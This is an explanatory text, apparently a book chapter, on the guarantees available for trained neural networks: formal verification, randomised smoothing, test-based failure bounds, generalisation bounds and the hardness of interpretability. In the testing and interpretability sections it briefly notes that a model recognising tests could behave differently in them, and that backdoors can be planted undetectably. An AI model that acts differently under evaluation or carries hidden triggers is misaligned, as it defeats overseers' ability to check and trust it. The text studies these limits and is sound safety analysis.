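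If P ≠ NP, hardness does limit the finished model, which cannot quickly solve every instance of an NP-hard problem. Neither can the people who supervise it, and a model can be far more capable than they are, or far more dangerous than they expect, without solving the worst cases.

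## What can be guaranteed about a trained network, whichever minimum it reached?

The debate theorem gives a guarantee only if training brings both debaters close to their best possible play. Other guarantees concern the finished network. Once training stops, the weights are fixed and define a single function. Whether that function has a given property does not depend on how training found the weights, so a guarantee about it does not require knowing how far the loss is from its global minimum.

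Take again the two-point example with a = 1, where the network is

f(x) = max(0, x) + c·max(0, x − 1),

and every value of c gives a global minimum. Suppose the output must never exceed 1.2 for any input between −2 and 2. With c = −1 this is true, because the output levels off at 1. With c = 0 it is false, because the output at x = 2 is 2. The training loss is the same in both cases, but anyone who has the weights can tell them apart. A badly trained network can pass the same check. If it outputs zero everywhere, it gets the second training point wrong but never exceeds 1.2.

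### Proving a property for every input

Formal verification means proving that a network has a stated property for every input in a stated set. The set is usually a box, which gives a range for each input variable, and the property is usually an inequality between outputs. A verifier is a program that attempts this proof. It may prove the property, find a counterexample (an input that violates the property), or end without an answer.

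The simplest proofs use intervals. To find the largest possible value of a weighted sum, we take the upper end of the range for each input with a positive weight and the lower end for each input with a negative weight. For the network with c = −1 and x between −2 and 2, this gives:

- The first neuron receives x and outputs something between 0 and 2.
- The second receives x − 1, which lies between −3 and 1, and outputs something between 0 and 1.
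- The network's output is the first minus the second, so it lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2.

These bounds are correct but loose, since the true range is 0 to 1. An output of 2 would require the first neuron to output 2 while the second outputs 0, and no single x does both. Intervals ignore this dependence between neurons, and the errors build up from layer to layer. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) replaced a more precise method with intervals in parts of several networks. The bounds moved by up to about 6 in networks with four layers and by more than 700 in one with six.

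The more precise method, called CROWN, bounds each neuron by straight lines in place of fixed numbers. For x between −2 and 2, max(0, x) is never above ½x + 1. The second neuron's output, max(0, x − 1), is never below ½(x − 1). The network's output is therefore at most

½x + 1 − ½(x − 1) = 1.5.

The terms in x cancel, which cannot happen with intervals. But the bound of 1.5 is still above 1.2, so the property remains unproved. No other slope for the lower line gives a better bound.

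Splitting the inputs at x = 0 completes the proof. For x below 0, both neurons output zero, and so does the network. For x from 0 to 2, the first neuron outputs exactly x. The second outputs at least x − 1, so the network's output is at most x − (x − 1) = 1. In this method, called branch and bound, a verifier computes bounds and splits the problem wherever they are too loose, often into cases where a particular ReLU is active or inactive. It repeats this until it has settled every part or run out of time.

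### Why exact checking is hard but often works

A network with n ReLUs has up to 2^n combinations of active and inactive neurons, and in the worst case branch and bound must examine a large share of them. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. This can be shown by encoding 3-SAT, as can the hardness of training.

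Give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable in the formula. For the clause "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", add a neuron that computes

max(0, x₂ − x₁ − x₃).

When the inputs are all 0 or 1, this is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. For each variable, two more neurons compute max(0, x_i) − max(0, 2x_i − 1), which is zero at 0 and at 1 and positive in between. The output is the sum of all these terms. No term is negative, so the output is zero exactly when every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. The property "the output is always above zero" therefore holds exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula.

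As with training, this is a worst-case result. Katz and colleagues tested their method on 45 prototype networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, which allow about 2 × 10^90 combinations of active and inactive units. They still proved several properties, for example that the network always reports no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away. For many ReLUs, the method never had to consider the active and inactive cases separately, which shrank the search by an order of magnitude or more.

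A neuron needs no split if it is active on the whole box or inactive on the whole box, as many neurons are when the box is small. The difficulty of proving a property therefore depends on how a network computes its function as well as on the function itself. For example, a program called Relusplitter rewrites a network so that its outputs stay the same but more of its neurons need splitting, which makes the same property harder to prove.

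### What verifiers can now check

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 tools. The networks and properties included these:

| Network | Weights | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers for chatbots | 4,000 | The class stays the same for all points in a box around a sentence |
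| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice is right for given ranges of positions and speeds |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label survives a tiny change to every pixel |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | The prediction stays in range and moves in the right direction |
| Power-grid planning | 4,000 to 680,000 | The plan breaks physical limits by no more than a set tolerance |
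| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | The label survives small changes to the image |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | The label survives changes to between one pixel and all of them |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines optimised linear bounds with branch and bound and can work on thousands of subproblems at once on a graphics processor. It settled 94% of the problems in the main track (3,164 of 3,373), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A deliberately simple tool that used linear bounds without splitting found 1,007 counterexamples but only 544 proofs. Splitting does not explain the whole difference, because the simple tool ran without a graphics processor. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems, although its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

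The 94% is the success rate on a selected set of problems, not on a typical network and property. Tool developers voted on which benchmarks to include in the main track, and the people who proposed benchmarks chose problems of suitable difficulty, sometimes after removing the easy ones. VGG16 supplied only 18 of the 3,373 problems, so the total doesn't show whether any tool solved them.

Kaulen measured this more systematically on six image classifiers trained in ways meant to make them easy to verify. For each of 10,000 test images per network, the verifier α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds to check whether small changes to the image could change the label. It ran out of time on 5% of the images overall. The results also show that a more accurate classifier can come with a weaker guarantee. In one pair of networks, tested with shifts of up to 2 levels in each 256-level colour value, the wider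 network classified 85.4% of the unchanged images correctly, against 83.5% for the narrower one. But the verifier could certify only 60.3% of the wider network's answers, against 66.0% for the narrower one, and it ran out of time on 14.3% of the images, against 6.6%.

Memory also limits which networks can be verified. Vorobyov and Ilyushin verified a network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, whose weights take up about 4 gigabytes. Verifying it required 27 gigabytes of memory on one graphics processor, or half as much on each of two. They also completed a proof for the larger of the two CIFAR-100 classifiers.

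For language models, the results are much weaker. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checks whether GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million weights, keeps the same prediction for the next token under small changes to the numbers that represent the text. At one size of change, the method certified 40% of the inputs tested. But it relies on doubling an estimated error as a safety margin. Random and adversarial searches found no false certificates with this margin, whereas a multiplier of 1.5 had allowed some. These searches are good evidence that the margin is large enough, but they do not prove it for every input in the region.

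Even a complete proof is only as reliable as the program that produced it. In the competition, NeuralSAT gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one. A false proof can also go unnoticed if no tool finds the counterexample. To detect such errors, one benchmark includes hidden counterexamples that standard searches tend to miss. Ladner and colleagues hope tools will eventually output proofs that a separate program can check. A proof also may not hold for the network as it actually runs, because many verifiers model the network with exact numbers while it computes with rounded ones.

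### Why nobody can verify that a model is harmless

Every property in the competition is a statement about numbers, such as "the first output is at least as large as the second", which is either true or false for each input. "The answer is harmless" has no definite truth value until someone defines which answers are harmful. A list of harmful answers would be far too long, because GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10^470 texts of 100 tokens. Whether a text is harmful can also depend on facts outside it. A paragraph on lethal drug doses may help a nurse avoid a mistake or a poisoner plan a murder.

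*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) therefore leaves the definition of harm to a judge that labels each text as harmful or harmless. The judge could be a list of forbidden words, a trained classifier or a person. A list of words is precise enough for a formal proof, but a model can give dangerous advice without using any of them. If the judge is another neural network, a proof could at best show that this network labels every answer harmless, not that its labels are correct.

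Much of the problem remains outside the proof for the sentence classifiers in the competition. One of them recognises when a user asks whether a chatbot is a person, so that the chatbot can answer truthfully. The benchmark includes variations of each such question, made by changing letters or words and by having a language model rephrase it. Another model converted each variation into 30 numbers. The verifier had to prove that the classifier recognises every point in the smallest box containing all of a question's variations.

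Such a proof covers infinitely many points, but a user's phrasing of the question may fall outside the box. The proof also doesn't cover the model that turns sentences into numbers, or what the chatbot says after the classifier recognises the question. The part with the guarantee has 4,000 weights, and most of the behaviour that matters comes from the much larger models around it.

### Certifying a classifier by adding noise

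Randomised smoothing gives guarantees for classifiers too large for exact verification, and it needs no access to the weights. To classify an image x, we make many copies of it, add random normal noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value in each copy, and record the class the network assigns to each. The smoothed classifier returns the most common class.

Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy of x receives the most common class, A, and let p_B be the probability of the second most common. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the smoothed classifier also returns A for every image within distance

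R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

of x. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the two values are 2.33 and −2.33, so R ≈ 1.16.

The formula works because a small change to the image only slightly changes the distribution of its noisy copies. Moving the image by a distance d moves every copy by d. The worst case occurs when the boundary of class A is a plane at right angles to the movement. Then p_A falls to Φ(2.33 − d/σ) and p_B rises to Φ(−2.33 + d/σ). At d = 0.5 they are 0.91 and 0.09, so A still wins. They become equal only at d = 1.16. The argument does not depend on the network's architecture or training.

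Cohen and colleagues built a classifier for ImageNet whose answers were correct and certified for 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5. They noted that no other certified defence had been shown to work on ImageNet. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of size 0.5 can shift one colour value by half its range. But an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and a change of that size spread equally over all of them shifts each by only about 0.0013, a third of the smallest step in an ordinary image file.

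The guarantee does not cover changes that seem simple to a person but are large in this distance, such as rotating the image or photographing the same object in the rain. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that with Gaussian noise the certified region can only be a ball around the image, although other kinds of noise allow other shapes. The guarantee also applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network. It ensures only that the answer stays the same, so the answer can still be wrong. If the smoothed classifier mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, it may do so for every image within the radius.

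### What follows when every test passes

Testing is the easiest way to get a guarantee about a large language model. Suppose the model fails with probability p each time someone uses it. It then passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, which is below 5% if p is above about 3/n. So after n tests without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, 2.996, rounded up.

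With 10,000 tests and no failures, the bound is 0.03%. A model used a billion times could still fail 300,000 times. Testers would need three million tests without a failure to lower the bound to one failure in a million uses.

Nazeri and colleagues apply an exact version of this method, the Clopper-Pearson interval, to the probability that a model answers a given prompt harmfully. When no sample is harmful, their upper bound at 95% confidence is about 3.7/n. This is slightly weaker than a one-sided bound because the interval also allows for errors in the other direction. A similar calculation applies to randomised smoothing, where p_A must be estimated from samples. If all of 1,000 noisy copies receive class A, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that p_A is at least 0.997. For σ = 0.5, this limits the certified radius to about 1.37, however stable the classifier is. Using 10,000 copies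 raises the limit to only about 1.72.

The bound applies only if future uses come from the same source as the tests. Suppose a model always fails on one kind of request and never on others, and that kind makes up one in 10,000 prompts from that source. A set of 10,000 tests has a 37% chance of containing no such request, in which case the model passes them all. If such requests make up a tenth of real use, the model then fails 10% of the time, more than 300 times the bound. An attacker can raise the failure rate further by searching for prompts that cause failures.

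Small changes in settings can matter too. One example is temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. In an example from Nazeri and colleagues, a model produced no harmful samples in response to one prompt at a temperature of 0.7, but four in response to the same prompt at 1.0. A bound from the tests at 0.7 would not apply at 1.0. It also would not apply to a model that recognises tests and behaves differently in them.

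Failures that the judge misses also weaken the bound. If the judge detects only half of all failures, passing n tests bounds the true failure rate at 6/n. If developers retrain the model to fix a failure, they need new tests, because a perfect score on the old ones no longer supports the bound.

### Generalisation bounds for language models

A generalisation bound limits how much worse a model can do on new examples than on its training data. Unlike a test, it needs no separate data. But training selects the model for doing well on the training data, so its training error understates its error on new examples.

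For a model chosen before anyone sees the data, the chance that m independent examples understate its error rate by more than t is at most e^(−2mt²). Training chooses from many possible models, and some of them may look good by luck. But there are at most 2^C models that we can describe in C bits, so the chance that any of them is that lucky is at most 2^C·e^(−2mt²). If we set this equal to a small number δ and solve for t, we find that with probability at least 1 − δ,

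error on new examples ≤ training error + √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2m)).

With 100,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and a model that compresses to 10,000 bits, the last term is 0.19. The model's error rate on new examples is therefore at most 19 percentage points higher than on the training examples. If the model compresses only to a million bits, the term is 1.86. This bound is called vacuous because an error rate can never exceed 1.

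The bound depends on the training error and the size of the compressed model, but not on how training found the model. Low training error makes the bound stronger, whether or not other weights would do better. The need for compression makes the bound difficult to apply to language models, which have billions of weights.

In 2024, Lotfi and colleagues published the first non-vacuous bounds for language models. They initially counted each document as one example, because the tokens in a document depend on one another. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) explains that modern language models have hundreds of times more weights than training documents. To get a useful bound, Lotfi and colleagues had to compress the model more than a hundredfold, which ruined its performance. They then found a way to count individual tokens instead and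 obtained a bound for LLaMA-2. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that this bound covers a version of LLaMA-2 with weights rounded to 2 bits and may not hold for the original.

Finzi and colleagues improved the method and applied it to the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 12 billion weights. In a typical case, with 20 training tokens per weight and 3 bits per weight, the training loss is about 2, and the bound guarantees that the loss on new tokens is at most about 1.8 higher. Guessing at random from 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8. The geometric mean of the probability the model gives the correct token is about 14% in training, and the bound guarantees at least about 2% on new tokens. They predict that the bound becomes tighter as models grow, partly because rounding the weights does less damage to larger models.

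The "new tokens" in the theorem are fresh draws of each next token, with the training text kept as context. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover new documents, much less conversations with users.

Another approach counts the features a model uses internally rather than counting its weights. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) obtains a bound of 14.84 bits per token for GPT-2 Small, whose measured loss is 7.37 bits. Random guessing gives 15.62 bits, so the bound is barely informative. For Gemma-2B, a model with about two billion weights, the bound is 13.60 bits, compared with 17.97 for random guessing.

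**Bounds after reinforcement learning.** The tightest results apply to a small change in an existing model. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, study models that learn from tasks with answers a program can check, such as mathematics and programming. The starting model is fixed in advance, so only the change in the weights counts towards the compressed size. They first train a model in the usual way, then train a second one to imitate it while changing as few as one adjustable number. On average this makes the change about 15,000 times more compressible and keeps 84% to 97% of the first model's performance.

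For example, with 10,000 training prompts, a 100-bit change would give a gap of about 6.4 percentage points if the researchers sample many answers to each prompt. The bounds that Zhu and colleagues report for billion-parameter models lie within 6% to 11% of the measured accuracy. They hold for new prompts from the same source as the training prompts. The starting model must also not have seen those prompts, which is hard to rule out for a model trained on much of the internet. If the checking program accepts a shortcut, that shortcut counts as a success in the bound.

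Fresh test data usually give a stronger guarantee. With 10,000 prompts that played no part in choosing the model, the compression term disappears and the gap shrinks from 6.4 to about 1.2 percentage points. Generalisation bounds are therefore more useful for explaining why large models do well on new data than for certifying a particular model. The bounds also limit only the average error, so a model that satisfies one could still make a rare but disastrous error.

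### Looking inside the network

Tests can miss a behaviour that a rare input triggers, so researchers also try to understand a network's internal computation. For example, they look for circuits, which are small groups of neurons that explain a given behaviour. But answering exact questions about a network's internals can be as hard as verification.

Even deciding whether a neuron ever does anything is NP-hard. Take the neurons that represent the clauses of a 3-SAT formula, restrict the inputs to 0 and 1, and add a neuron in the next layer that computes

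max(0, 1 − the number of false clauses).

This neuron is active only on inputs that satisfy the formula, so to find out whether it is ever active, we would have to determine whether the formula has a solution. We could run the network on millions of inputs without seeing the neuron activate and still not know whether some other input would activate it.

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved that many versions of the circuit-finding problem are intractable for ordinary layered networks, and that several remain intractable even if an approximate answer is enough. Some less demanding versions have fast algorithms. The hardness results are also worst-case, so researchers may still find useful circuits in a particular network. Finding a harmful mechanism is informative, but failing to find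 one doesn't prove that none exists.

Deliberately hidden behaviour can be even harder to detect. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can detect certain behaviours planted in a classifier.

### The guarantees compared

Debate appears in the last row as an example of a guarantee that does depend on how well training optimises.

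| Guarantee | What it assumes | Needs a global optimum? | Largest scale shown | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A property holds for every input in a box | An exact definition of the property, and a verifier without errors | No | Image classifier with about 3.8 million weights | Vorobyov and Ilyushin |
| The next token stays the same under small changes | A safety margin, tested by sampling, is large enough | No | GPT-2, 124 million weights | *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* |
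| The class stays the same within a radius | Changes are small in total squared size, and the classifier votes over noisy copies | No | ImageNet classifiers | Cohen and colleagues |
| The failure rate is at most about 3/n | Independent tests that resemble real use, and a reliable judge | No | Any model that testers can run often enough | Nazeri and colleagues |
| The loss on new tokens is close to the training loss | A compressible model, and contexts from the training text | No | Language models with up to 12 billion weights | Finzi and colleagues |
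| Accuracy on new prompts is close to training accuracy | A very compressible change to the model, and prompts from the same source | No | Models with billions of weights | Zhu and colleagues |
| Debate gives mostly correct answers | Stable arguments, and debaters that can make them | Yes, approximately, for both players | Theorem only | Brown-Cohen and colleagues |
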